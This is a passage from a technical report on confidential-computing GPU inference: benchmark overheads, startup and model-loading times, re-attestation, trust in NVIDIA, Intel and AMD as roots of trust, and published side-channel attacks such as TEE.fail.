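| Asynchronous scheduling off | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,282 | 3,981 | 4,296 | 24% |
| Separate thread | Qwen3.6-27B, 128 requests | 4,653 | 3,629 | 3,942 | 31% |
| Separate thread | Qwen3.6-27B, 512 requests | 6,020 | 5,026 | 5,518 | 49% |

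The paper's summary understates the loss. The separate thread closed about half of the gap and brought the patched server to 92% of ordinary throughput, but the summary says it closed up to 92% of the gap. Similarly, Yin and Wang put the remaining loss for the mixture-of-experts model at about 5%, with asynchronous scheduling turned off on both the confidential and the ordinary server. An operator who moves from a normally configured server to a confidential one would still lose 19%.

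The setting worked much better for restoring KV caches. In a test that repeatedly moved caches back to the GPU, it cut the time to first token from 935 to 413 ms, compared with 405 ms without confidential mode. The setting is a sensible first step for an operator using unpatched vLLM because it requires no new code and is easy to reverse. Verma and Drean are working on patches for vLLM and report reducing the overhead for Gemma by 40% in some experiments.

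### How reliable the benchmarks are

Most of these measurements come from companies with a commercial interest in the result. NVIDIA sells the chips. Tinfoil, where Verma and Drean work, and Phala, where Yin and Wang work, sell confidential inference. Khan and colleagues work at Confidential AI. Two of the four researchers on the Schambach paper work at Scontain, whose software the paper tests. Wang and colleagues work at Anonym, part of Mozilla. Chrapek and colleagues are at ETH Zurich, but Intel supported their work and supplied hardware.

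These interests do not all bias the results in the same direction. Tinfoil and Phala published some of the highest losses, and both have reason to show that an expert can reduce them. A more common problem is that authors choose which configuration to headline. The figures of 98% of normal speed and 1.5% loss come from tuned servers, and a customer who installs a standard engine may get a very different result.

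Many of the figures also come from single runs. Khan and colleagues measured MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs in four sessions, with 32 requests, 1,024-token prompts and 2,048-token replies. Two sessions with single runs gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, and two with five runs per mode gave medians of 3.6% and 2.8%. A difference of one or two percentage points between single runs therefore means little. An early test showed a 16% loss for a workload that actually lost 2%, because previous programs had left the GPU in a faulty state. After that, Khan and colleagues restarted the system before each measurement.

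Yin and Wang had the B300 for a limited time and ran most of their headline tests once. Besides the losses of 22 to 26% in the table, they measured a 13% loss for Qwen3.6-27B in another test, which they attribute to startup effects included in the average. Verma and Drean generally ran each inference test once per mode. For one request to Kimi K2.6 on eight GPUs, the server kept 52% of its throughput according to one of their tables and 46% according to another. The second figure matches the 118% increase in latency.

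The evidence is therefore good enough to distinguish a 3% throughput loss from a 30% loss, but not to rank two services that lose 3% and 5%.

### Planning capacity

If an operator can spread the load evenly and accepts the same latency limits, an ordinary service that needs 100 GPUs would need 104 with a 3% loss, 118 with a 15% loss and 143 with a 30% loss. Confidential servers can reach their limit with fewer requests, so the operator should repeat the test at the highest expected load, with the real model and typical prompt and reply lengths.

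Confidential mode can also raise electricity costs. Khan and colleagues conclude that it does not increase energy use, because a GPU that waits more draws less power, but that GPU also produces fewer tokens. In the unpatched Qwen3-8B test with 64 requests, power fell by 21% and throughput by 39%, so the GPU used 29% more energy per token. Energy per token hardly changed for the model that lost only 1.7% of its throughput.

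Confidential mode reserves about 700 MB of the 183 GB of usable memory on a B200, which slightly reduces the space for KV caches.

### Vera Rubin and Intel processors

For Vera Rubin, NVIDIA promises "performance comparable to unencrypted models", which is too vague for buyers to plan with. The chip's encrypted direct links should reduce the overhead of copying data, but may not do the same for kernel launches and exchanges between GPUs. Blackwell's percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to Vera Rubin's losses, which could be higher or lower.

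A small model can also run on a CPU alone. Chrapek and colleagues tested this on Intel processors with built-in units for matrix arithmetic. On a single processor, Llama 2 7B lost 5.5 to 10.7% of its throughput in a TDX VM compared with running directly on the machine, though part of that loss would occur in any virtual machine. Across two processors, the overhead rose to between 12 and 24%.

At the cloud prices of the time, generating a token with small batches and 128-token prompts cost up to twice as much on a confidential H100 as on these processors. The CPU's advantage disappeared at a batch size of 128, and longer prompts also favored the GPU. A confidential CPU is therefore a reasonable choice for a small model with light traffic, but not for the models with hundreds of billions of weights that NVIDIA and Khan et al. tested.

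## One-off startup latency

Booting a confidential VM, attesting it and loading the model add latency once per start, while throughput losses recur with every token. No published benchmark appears to time the whole startup sequence on one machine. Asad and Grunseid left attestation and VM startup out of *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, and Wang and colleagues left the case where the model is not yet loaded for future work. A timeline therefore has to combine results from several systems.

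### From power-on to the first answer

Three of the four sources in the table measured parts of a GPU server: Yin and Wang; Schambach and colleagues; and *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025). Bodea's group built Omega, which runs AI agents on an AMD server with an H100. The fourth source, *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025), timed VMs for short programs that a cloud starts on demand.

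| Stage | Published time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the GPU into confidential mode | None | |
| Activate a GPU partition | 10–20 s | Yin and Wang, B300 |
| Boot the confidential VM | 8.3 s (ordinary VM: 3.7 s) | *Confidential Serverless Computing* |
| | About 18 s (ordinary VM: 6.5 s) | Bodea and colleagues |
| Accept the VM's memory | None separately | |
| Set up the SPDM session | None | |
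| Attest the CPU and GPU | 1.2 s | Schambach and colleagues, H200 |
| | 8.3 s | Bodea and colleagues, H100 |
| Attest the model | 15.6 s | Bodea and colleagues |
| Obtain the decryption key | None | |
| Decrypt the weights | None | |
| Load the weights | 8.4–287 s | Yin and Wang, B300 |
| Compile code and record CUDA graphs | None in confidential mode | |

The shortest times add up to about 28 seconds without model attestation, and the longest add up to almost six minutes with it. These totals are rough because they combine times from different machines and leave out the stages that nobody has timed.

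A confidential VM boots slowly partly because the CPU has to create its key and encrypt and measure its initial memory. The VM must also accept each page of private memory before using it, which takes longer the more memory it has. Wang and colleagues' GPU machine had 234 GB of memory, so boot times measured on small VMs may underestimate those of inference servers. *Performance Study of Serverless Workloads in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which boot time rose by up to 231% on AMD SEV-SNP and 394% on Intel TDX. A 394% increase would lengthen a 3.7-second boot to 18 seconds.

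A slow boot can have causes other than confidential mode. Red Hat's *Long Boot Times for VMs with GPUs in OpenShift Container Platform 4.19* describes delays of 10 to 30 minutes in VMs with directly assigned GPUs and does not mention confidential computing. An operator should time an ordinary VM with the same GPU before attributing the delay to confidential mode.

Schambach and colleagues measured a mean attestation time of 1.16 seconds over 100 runs, which is a lower bound. They ran the verifier on the same host as the VM and cached Intel's certificates in advance. They also skipped Intel's check of the quote, because their CPU was a pre-production model, and ignored GPU measurements that their verifier did not recognize. Bodea and colleagues used an attestation service over HTTPS, and attestation took 8.3 seconds. Calls to outside services may explain part of the difference, but the hardware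 and verification software also differed.

Checking the model's identity can take longer than checking the machine. Omega's other tests used Llama 3.1 8B, which takes up roughly 8.5 GB at about one byte per weight. If the 15.6 seconds were for that model and were mostly spent hashing, the server hashed about 0.55 GB per second. At that rate, the 397 GB Qwen model would take about 12 minutes. Hashing blocks on several CPU cores would be faster, and dm-verity can check each block as the server reads it.

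Loading secret weights also requires a decryption key. Confidential AI describes how its broker releases the key but not how long this takes. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) gives no times either. It describes Targon, a network that rents out GPUs on machines with untrusted owners. Targon encrypts each VM's entire disk, and a small program requests the key early in the boot. The VM cannot finish booting until Intel Trust Authority has verified its quote, so any delay in attestation delays the boot.

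Decryption itself should be fairly quick. Asad and Grunseid found that one CPU core can process up to 13.9 GB per second with the cipher that protects GPU transfers. At that speed, decrypting a 59 GiB model would take less than five seconds. This is only an estimate, because disk encryption works somewhat differently.

After loading the weights, the inference engine compiles code, works out how much memory is left for the KV cache and records its CUDA graphs. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) times these stages separately, but on ordinary RTX A6000 GPUs. Asad and Grunseid measured an extra 12 microseconds per kernel launch, at which rate 100,000 launches would add 1.2 seconds. The delay may be longer, because the first launch of each kernel is unusually slow.

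### Loading the weights

Yin and Wang loaded GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, into vLLM with five loaders. The model takes up 59 GiB in 15 files. The last column divides its size by the loading time on the B300:

| Loader | B300 | RTX Pro 6000 | Average rate, B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 287.1 s | 287.4 s | 0.22 GB/s |
| Default with eight threads | 56.8 s | 66.8 s | 1.1 GB/s |
| fastsafetensors | 36.3 s | 36.8 s | 1.7 GB/s |
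| Eight reusable secure contexts | 20.0 s | 20.5 s | 3.2 GB/s |
| Eight contexts created in advance | 8.4 s | 8.8 s | 7.6 GB/s |

Confidential mode was on in every run, so the 34-fold gap between the first and last rows reflects the difference between loaders, not the overhead of confidential mode. The paper's summary nevertheless calls it a "34x model-load slowdown" and attributes it to the protected link between the VM and the GPU.

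The link's speed sets a lower limit on loading time. Since 59 GiB is 63.4 GB:

- Confidential mode off: 63.4 GB ÷ 55.5 GB/s = 1.1 s
- Confidential mode on: 63.4 GB ÷ 11.3 GB/s = 5.6 s

At full transfer speed, confidential mode would add only about 4.5 seconds. The default loader used 2% of the bandwidth available in confidential mode, so most of its 287 seconds must have a cause other than the bandwidth limit.

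That cause is probably the reading and unpacking of files, which an ordinary server has to do as well. Eight threads made the default loader five times as fast, and faster protected copies are unlikely to explain the gain. Asad and Grunseid found that extra CPU threads do not speed up these copies within one context: the rate was 10.2 GB per second with one or four threads and 7.8 with eight. Only a run with confidential mode off could settle the question.

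Extra contexts help because they can copy data to the GPU in parallel. Yin and Wang's loader divides the files among eight contexts, then assembles the model with fast copies inside GPU memory.

Creating the eight contexts takes 5.2 seconds, destroying them takes 3.9 and reserving CPU memory for them takes 0.3, a total of 9.4 seconds. The fastest loader still does this work, but creates the contexts before loading begins and destroys them in the background afterward. A server gets the full benefit only if it can create the contexts while doing other work. Yin and Wang label this result "warm", so a completely cold server might take longer.

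A version of the loader that opened new contexts for each file took 253.7 seconds. Yin and Wang blame the time spent creating and destroying contexts. But even doing this for all eight contexts with each of the 15 files would have taken only 141 seconds, so something else must have slowed the loader too.

Their best loader averaged 7.6 GB per second, less than a quarter of the 34.2 GB per second they measured as the maximum rate for several processes, although they write that it approaches that maximum. Each B300 time comes from a single run, but the similar times on the RTX Pro 6000 make a large error unlikely.

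Larger models do not necessarily take much longer to load, because each GPU has its own protected session and all the GPUs can load their shares at the same time. Splitting the 397 GB Qwen model over eight GPUs puts about 50 GB on each, which takes five seconds to load at 10 GB per second. The server's storage would have to supply 80 GB per second to sustain that rate on all eight.

### Spreading the cost over time

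A 287-second load takes up 8% of an hour but only 0.3% of a day, so it hardly matters for a server that runs for weeks.

A steady throughput loss soon exceeds the one-off startup delay. At a 3% loss, a server loses the equivalent of 287 seconds of work every 2.7 hours. With the 8.4-second loader, the lost work exceeds the loading time in less than five minutes. Operators of long-running servers therefore gain more from tuning the inference engine than from speeding up the loader. A faster loader is more useful to operators who often start servers or change models.

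### Adding capacity, swapping models and recovering from failures

Autoscaling means starting and stopping servers as demand changes. Suppose demand grows by one server's worth of requests every minute. If a server takes six minutes to start, the operator has to keep about six spare servers running or start each server six minutes before it is needed. With a 30-second startup, one spare server is enough.

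Yin and Wang conclude that confidential GPUs can serve changing demand if loading takes 8.4 seconds, but not if it takes 287 seconds. They don't account for the other startup steps, and activating a partition on the same server takes longer than the fastest load. An operator can avoid much of the delay by booting and attesting VMs before they are needed.

Omega reduces startup time by running many agents in one confidential VM. An agent starts in about a tenth of a second, compared with 18 seconds if it gets its own VM. In a simulation of 10,000 agents on 64 machines, separate confidential VMs had a median scheduling delay of 1.8 seconds, but the slowest 1% of requests waited at least 38 seconds. The prototype did not yet include the planned hardware isolation between agents, so it does not show that sharing a VM is as safe as using separate ones.

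Swapping models repeats the loading stage without rebooting the VM. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) served three models of 16 to 27 GB on a single H100, with only one model loaded at a time. In 20-minute runs, they varied the pattern of requests and the rules for batching them. They set deadlines of 40, 60 and 80 seconds, which suit work such as processing invoices rather than live chat.

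| Deadline | Met with confidential mode off | Met with confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| 40 s | 70% | 50% |
| 60 s | 85% | 70% |
| 80 s | Over 90% | Over 90% |

Confidential mode reduced throughput by 31 to 41%. The difference came mainly from loading models, because a running model processed requests at the same rate in both modes and unloading took at most 0.01 seconds. The GPU spent less than half its time on inference in either mode.

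Small batches met the most deadlines because requests spent less time waiting for a batch to fill, but larger batches had higher throughput. The study used a driver from 2024, and a modern loader might narrow the gap. The load times also covered only the model and its tokenizer. A service that promises a particular model would have to check the new weights at each swap and, if they were secret, get another key.

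If a model does not fit in GPU memory, the loading delay recurs throughout inference. *PipeLLM* (2024) tested a 132 GB model on an H100 with 80 GB of memory, so the server had to keep moving weights in and out. Confidential mode reduced throughput by up to 88.2%. Asad and Grunseid advise keeping both weights and KV caches on the GPU.

If only the inference program crashes, the VM can restart it and reload the model. If the VM crashes or the GPU needs a reset, the server has to repeat most of the startup timeline. Targon's key broker also ties each VM to the machine's internet address, so if the address changes, the VM can never unlock its disk again and the owner has to request a new one.

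### How often to repeat attestation

A GPU in the ready state keeps working until its next reset, but users still need later checks to cover new connections and catch revoked certificates or changed software.

Targon repeats attestation about every 72 minutes. A separate computer, the validator, sends a new nonce, and the VM returns a TDX quote that covers the GPU's report. If any check fails, Targon takes the machine offline and moves its work elsewhere. Even if each check took 8.3 seconds, the checks would take up only 0.2% of the time, and the server can probably keep answering requests meanwhile. More frequent checks would add little overhead and would leave a bad machine less time to receive work.

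Omega takes 25.5 seconds to attest the platform, the model and the agent. To avoid repeating all of this for each answer, Bodea and colleagues reuse the results for parts that rarely change and attest only the rest. Attesting a user's input and output adds about 0.2 seconds. The reused results don't reflect changes made since the last full check.

### If the vendor's service is down

Servers that are already running can keep producing tokens during an outage of Intel's or NVIDIA's attestation service, but new servers cannot obtain their keys if the key broker depends on that service. An outage therefore does the most harm when an operator is adding capacity or replacing failed machines.

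Regular re-attestation can spread an outage to healthy servers. Targon takes a machine offline if its key broker cannot verify Intel's answer, and Patidar and colleagues describe no grace period. An outage that lasted through one round of checks could take every machine offline, leaving none to take over the work.

When the service does not answer, an operator could instead accept a machine's last good result for a limited time, such as two hours. The operator would still shut the machine out at once if the service reported a failure. A dishonest host could exploit this grace period by blocking the query, so the key broker should release no new keys during that time. A local verifier with stored data keeps working during an outage but may miss a recent revocation.

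## Trust in the silicon vendor's root

Premise 1 is that the chip is genuine and its signing key is secret. Every check on a GPU's report ends at NVIDIA's root certificate, and every check on the confidential VM ends at one that Intel or AMD owns. A user can verify each signature below the root but has to trust the company that owns the root.

### What each vendor has to do right

| Duty | NVIDIA | Intel or AMD |
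|---|---|---|
| Protect the chips' keys | Fuse an identity key into each GPU and let no copy escape | Fuse secrets into each CPU and guard the copies they keep |
| Guard the certificate authority | Certify only keys inside real GPUs | Certify only keys inside real CPUs |
| Sign honest firmware | The VBIOS and the code for the FSP, GSP and SEC2 | Microcode, and the TDX module or the firmware of AMD's security processor |
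| Publish correct reference data | Hashes for each driver and VBIOS version | Current firmware versions and security levels |
| Revoke promptly and impartially | Online answers about each certificate | Revocation lists |

NVIDIA also decides what the GPU measures. Hashing every register and all the memory would be impractical, so the chip measures only its firmware and the registers NVIDIA considers important for security. Other settings can change without affecting the attestation report.

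Nobody outside the factory can check how a key got into a chip. NVIDIA's assurance that the GPU never exposes its signing key does not cover the equipment that wrote the key into the fuses.

In the scheme Intel built for SGX, which TDX still relies on to sign quotes, each CPU has two fused secrets. The chip generates one itself, and Intel says it keeps no copy. Intel deliberately keeps a copy of the other, because a firmware update gives the CPU a new signing key that Intel has to certify without getting the CPU back. AMD's certificate service also certifies keys that change with the firmware version, so AMD must hold something from which it can compute them. With both companies, the user has to trust that nobody has stolen or misused this secret material, which is a weaker position than if the company kept none.

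### The argument from a dishonest or coerced vendor

The case against relying on attestation here has a simple structure:

1. A GPU in confidential mode runs any firmware that NVIDIA has signed, and no other.
2. NVIDIA decides which hashes count as good.
3. NVIDIA certifies the keys that sign the reports, and decides which certificates to revoke.
4. A verifier compares the report only with what NVIDIA has signed, published and certified.
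5. Harmful firmware that NVIDIA has signed and listed therefore passes every check.

Steps 1 to 3 describe NVIDIA's design accurately. If step 4 is also true, attestation cannot expose a dishonest vendor, or an honest one that a government has compelled to cooperate. Many customers also let NVIDIA's service make the comparison, so the company could return a false verdict without changing the firmware.

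NVIDIA could misuse these powers in at least three ways, each leaving a different trace. It could add a hidden function to a regular firmware release, but every customer would then have the harmful file, and a skilled one might find the function. It could sign a special version and a matching reference file for a single target, in which case the signed firmware would be evidence if the target kept it. Or it could certify a key that exists only in software, so that a program posing as a GPU could sign a valid report with the ordinary hashes. The only trace would be a certificate for a GPU that NVIDIA never built.

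None of these methods is enough by itself for NVIDIA to obtain a prompt. The machine is in someone else's data center, so somebody has to install the special firmware or the fake GPU, or collect what leaks from the real one. A malicious vendor would normally need help from the operator or an intruder on the host. This gives users some protection against a rogue NVIDIA employee, but much less against a government with legal power over both NVIDIA and the operator.

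NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee that the government sets policy and that NVIDIA's responsibility is to "comply fully" (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He was discussing US AI policy and export controls, not access to customers' data, so the remark is not evidence of a backdoor. But it does mean that users cannot count on NVIDIA to refuse a government order.

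### When an honest vendor's signature fails

Even a vendor acting in good faith can lose control of its signature. AMD's CPUs are meant to accept updates to their microcode, the lowest layer of their instructions, only if AMD has signed the updates. In 2025, Google security researchers got CPUs from Zen 1 to Zen 4 to accept microcode the researchers had written themselves.

The flaw was in how AMD hashed updates. A signature covers a short hash of an update rather than the update itself, so the scheme is safe only if nobody can construct different data with the same hash. AMD had used a function called AES-CMAC, which has this property only while its key is secret, but the CPUs all contained the same key, an example from a public standard. In the researchers' demonstration, a forged update made the CPU's random number instruction always return 4.

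Loading microcode requires administrator rights on the host. That makes a flaw less serious on most computers, but confidential computing is meant to protect against the host's administrator. An attestation report from a vulnerable machine could have carried a genuine AMD signature while the machine's operator controlled how the CPU executed instructions. AMD replaced the hash function and changed SEV-SNP's firmware so that a remote user can tell whether the host has the fix, but this check helps only users whose verifiers reject the older versions.

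NVIDIA also lost signing keys in February 2022, when the hacking group Lapsus$ stole internal data from the company and leaked two code-signing certificates along with their keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used them to disguise malware. These keys were for Windows software, so the theft is not evidence that anyone obtained the keys for GPU firmware, but it is a reason not to rule out a leak from NVIDIA.

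In 2023, a ransomware gang published data stolen from the computer maker MSI, including private keys that let firmware pass Intel's Boot Guard check on many MSI products. These keys are almost impossible to replace because Boot Guard relies on a key hash in the machine's fuses, which nobody can rewrite on a computer that a customer already owns. Any root of trust in silicon has this weakness, because being hard to change protects it from attackers but also makes it hard for the vendor to repair.

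### The dispute over the H20

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a Hopper chip made for the Chinese market. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reported that the regulator wanted an explanation and supporting documents. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, the regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and statements by unnamed American AI experts that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature.

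Neither reason is evidence that the H20 contained such a function. The first is about what some lawmakers wanted, and a company can have a mature technology without putting it in a particular product.

NVIDIA's reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, was just as hard to check. It says that NVIDIA's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. The post cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that gave the government access through stored keys. Researchers found serious flaws in that chip, which is a good argument against building a backdoor but does not establish that none exists. The post also recommends "independent validation" as part of sound security, yet cites no outside examination of the H20.

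Attestation could not have shown whether the H20's firmware contained a shutdown command, because the chip's hashes would match NVIDIA's list either way. Chinese authorities later discouraged companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). This doesn't establish whether they had found such a command, since they could also have acted because they distrusted a foreign supplier or wanted to help China's own chip makers.

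In December 2025 NVIDIA announced software that reports the condition of a customer's GPUs to an outside service, and repeated its denial of hardware tracking, kill switches and backdoors. The software is optional and can only read data, and customers can inspect the source code of the program that collects it. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, which relies on a Reuters report, adds that an optional feature can use the chip's confidential computing functions to indicate which country a GPU is in. A year later Huang described the product, Fleet Intelligence, as a tool against chip smuggling.

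NVIDIA's position is consistent if one accepts its distinction between software that customers choose to install and a control that they cannot remove. Congress may erase that distinction with the Chip Security Act, which would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for detecting illegal diversion. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allows mechanisms in software, firmware or hardware, as well as physical measures such as on-site audits (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The Commerce Department would choose among them within a year of enactment. In November 2026, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the annual defense act.

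Bill Foster, a congressman and cosponsor of the bill, maintains that NVIDIA could build a chip-tracking mechanism. An industry association that includes NVIDIA had called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but according to Foster, the company's representatives said in technical talks that of course they could do it (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. Reuters reported that Foster had earlier planned to go further, with rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting.

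A location check does not expose prompts, but the vendor could use the same signing power to install firmware that does. Before buying a chip, anyone can read a public law that requires location checks, but users would not see a secret order to change the firmware.

NVIDIA can already stop some confidential work by revoking a GPU's certificate. The GPU would keep running, but a key broker that follows NVIDIA's revocation status would withhold the model's decryption key the next time the workload started. For a customer with encrypted weights, the effect would be similar to a remote shutdown. The customer would get at most a short reason code, which would not be enough to tell whether NVIDIA acted because the GPU's key was stolen or for political reasons. Customers who write their own policy can overrule the revocation, but they risk trusting a GPU whose key has been stolen.

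### Which replies hold up

Step 4 is the weakest part of the argument, because a user can check a report against information that NVIDIA does not supply or can no longer change. Several common replies to the argument do not raise this objection.

NVIDIA has a commercial reason not to sign harmful firmware, since it would lose customers if they found out. This deters abuse but doesn't prevent or reveal it, and the deterrent is only as strong as the chance of discovery. Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold rigged cipher machines to more than 100 countries while the CIA secretly owned it, for much of that time jointly with West German intelligence. Suspicions surfaced earlier, but journalists did not document the arrangement until 2020. Reputation also doesn't protect against coercion, because a vendor compelled to sign harmful firmware can't refuse for the sake of its reputation.

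Because the boot code is immutable, NVIDIA cannot replace the first code that runs on a chip a customer already has. However, that code accepts any firmware NVIDIA signs, including later updates. A special version of the firmware would change the GPU's attestation key and the identifier in its certificate, so a customer who records these values may notice a change that no announced update explains. Immutability also means that mistakes in the boot code last as long as the chip. In 2018 researchers published a flaw in the boot code of NVIDIA's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch, that let someone with a cable run unsigned code. NVIDIA could correct it only in newly made chips.

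A local verifier with its own copy of the root certificate protects against a false verdict from the online service and a false root from a compromised driver. It doesn't protect against a dishonest NVIDIA, because the root is NVIDIA's. Pinning more than the root adds protection. A customer can store the hashes of firmware that others have used and examined for months and refuse anything newer, so a targeted update fails verification. A customer can also list the certificates of the GPUs it bought, which excludes a fake GPU with a newly issued certificate. Both measures take work, and the first delays security fixes until the customer approves them.

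A public firmware log, like Apple's log of its software images, would make firmware targeted at particular customers detectable if verifiers refused unlogged hashes. NVIDIA's reference-value service does not provide this protection, because it hands out signed files on request and can give one customer a different file from everyone else. A log would not reveal what the firmware does. It also would not catch a fake GPU, which reports ordinary hashes, unless it listed every device certificate that NVIDIA issued.

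Outside audits can reveal what firmware does only to the extent that auditors can inspect it. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, who reconstructed the H100's design, conclude that closed components, missing specifications and the system's complexity hinder full verification. NVIDIA's published diagrams show the three security processors but leave their precise functions largely undocumented. The patents contain more detail, but their language is broad enough to cover many possible designs.

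The researchers' results suggest how much openness matters. They could instrument NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver, but not CUDA's closed code. They intercepted the driver's commands to the GSP and decoded them with a list of 1,588 command types. The driver encrypts the commands but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plaintext, and a host that altered the bookkeeping might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands. The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA.

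Audits also go out of date. The driver's code suggests that from Blackwell onward SEC2 can start the GSP, which the FSP did on the H100. An auditor under contract could read the closed source and audit the firmware more thoroughly, but users would then have to trust the auditor and need a way to match the audited source to the signed file. Even so, of these measures, only audits could find a hidden function in firmware that every customer runs.

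Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU and NVIDIA for the GPU, and splitting trust this way increases the risk of exposure. The prompt is in plaintext in both the VM and the GPU, so an attacker needs to defeat only one of the two. If each vendor independently has a 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%. If the attacker needed to compromise both, the chance would be 0.01%.

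Gu and colleagues cite eight papers on flaws in AMD's CPU trusted execution technology, SEV-SNP, and four on flaws in Intel's, TDX. NVIDIA's attestation service can verify the CPU's measurements as well as the GPU's report, but a customer who uses it for both gives up the check that a second verifier would provide.

### Open roots and other vendors

Two open projects try to make the root inspectable by publishing their circuit designs and firmware. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA launched in 2022, is a block of circuitry that manufacturers build into larger chips to measure firmware and sign reports. OpenTitan, which Google and the nonprofit lowRISC announced in 2019, began as a design for a separate security chip.

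Caliptra reduces how much a buyer must trust the factory. The buyer can burn its own random values into the chip, and the chip mixes them into a second identity key that the buyer can certify independently. A copy of the factory's secret is not enough to compute this key. Caliptra can require the machine owner's signature on its firmware in addition to the manufacturer's, so the manufacturer cannot change the firmware alone. In a cloud, though, the operator owns the machine, so the second signature does not help a user who fears that the operator and the manufacturer will cooperate.

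Publishing the design of a root of trust does not let users verify the chip itself, because nobody can hash a physical circuit as they would firmware. A user who has read the whole design still has to trust that the manufacturer built it without additions. An open root also covers only measurement and signing. NVIDIA helped found Caliptra, but that does not open its GSP or SEC2 firmware, and a buyer still has to ask whether a given GPU contains Caliptra.

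Other accelerators distribute the powers differently:

| System | Signs the accelerator's firmware | Signs the CPU's firmware | Runs the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper or Blackwell GPU in a typical cloud | NVIDIA | Intel or AMD | Cloud company |
| Vera Rubin in a typical cloud | NVIDIA | NVIDIA | Cloud company |
| AMD accelerator with an AMD CPU | AMD | AMD | Cloud company |
| Google's Private AI Compute | Google | AMD | Google |
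| Private Cloud Compute on Apple's chips | Apple | Apple | Apple |

On Vera Rubin, the whole sealed region depends on NVIDIA, which makes both the CPU and the GPU. By the arithmetic above, this could be an improvement, since the user has to trust one fewer company, but NVIDIA's mistakes and its government's power over it then affect both chips. The same would be true of an AMD accelerator that joined an AMD confidential VM through SEV-TIO.

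Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025. It runs Google's models on TPUs, AI chips that Google both designs and operates, so Google would not need another company's help to misuse them. Buying a rival's GPUs at least means that one company writes the firmware and another operates the machine.

Apple combines the roles more completely than anyone else, and has also done the most to compensate. It takes high-resolution images of its own servers' components before sealing each machine, and checks the hardware again when it arrives at the data center. An outside observer monitors this process, after which Apple issues the machine's certificate. These checks and the public log of software images make several kinds of cheating detectable. However, Apple could still design a chip with a hidden function that neither the component images nor the software log would reveal.

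Apple does not control the hardware in Google's machines, so it requires two independent roots of trust for each sensitive component there. An attacker must defeat both roots to forge the evidence for one component, which is not the case with the usual pairing of CPU and GPU. This prevents a single vendor from faking the evidence for a machine that does not exist. If the component's maker signs harmful firmware, however, the second root can confirm only that the component is running what its maker released.

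## Side channels and physical attacks

Premise 5 is that nobody outside the TEE can read or alter the computation. Encryption and the GPU's firewall block direct access, but an attacker may still learn something through a side channel, such as how long a step takes or how much data it sends. An attacker with physical access may also attach equipment to the machine.

No design stops every side-channel or physical attack, so the important measure is the margin between what a vendor promises to stop and what attackers can do at a given cost. NVIDIA does not promise to stop attacks that open the GPU's package, which matters little to users as long as such attacks would probably destroy the chip. Intel and AMD do not promise to stop attacks that tap a server's memory modules, and since 2025 the equipment for those attacks has cost less than $1,000.

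### TEE.fail

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack, disclosed in October 2025, on servers with DDR5, the current type of server memory. They used an interposer, a device that sits between a memory module and its slot, to record the encrypted data passing through it. Earlier research had put the price of such a setup at around $170,000. Theirs cost under $1,000, and they argue that a hobbyist could assemble it from second-hand equipment. The attacker must also control the host's operating system, but the threat model for confidential computing already assumes that.

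The recordings are useful because Intel's and AMD's server CPUs encrypt memory deterministically, so the ciphertext depends on only three things:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext crosses the memory bus twice. An observer cannot decrypt it but can tell that the two values are equal. Intel's original SGX, for personal computers, had stronger encryption but supported only 512 MB of protected memory. Chuang and colleagues describe the weaker encryption as a tradeoff for raising that limit to 1 TB.

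Knowing which values are equal was enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message with ECDSA, a common signature method, a program picks a secret random number *k* for that one signature. It processes *k* in small pieces and uses each piece to look up an entry in a table. The researchers learned what each entry looked like when encrypted, so they could tell which ones the program fetched and reconstruct *k*. The private key *d* then follows from the two public parts of the signature, *r* and *s*, and the message's hash *h*:

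*d* = (*s* × *k* − *h*) ÷ *r* (mod *n*)

Here *n* is a public constant. A single signature gives away the key.

The stolen key was Intel's provisioning certification key (PCK), which certifies the keys that sign TDX quotes. With it, the researchers could certify their own signing key and produce quotes with any measurements they chose. The PCK came from machines that Intel's verification rated fully up to date, so a verifier had no reason to doubt the forged quotes. Premise 5 failed when the researchers read one machine's memory, and this made premise 1 false for every quote attributed to that machine.

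The researchers passed GPU attestation without attacking the GPU, by presenting a genuine report from an NVIDIA GPU in another computer as their own. They tested this on two applications built with Phala's dstack framework, one that hosted programming notebooks and one that was a front end for a language model. Both passed NVIDIA attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. Including the GPU report's hash in the CPU's quote would not have prevented this, because the researchers had forged the quote.

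TEE.fail shows that the GPU's report gives little assurance without a trustworthy report from the CPU. It does not show that anyone can read an H100's memory or forge its signature.

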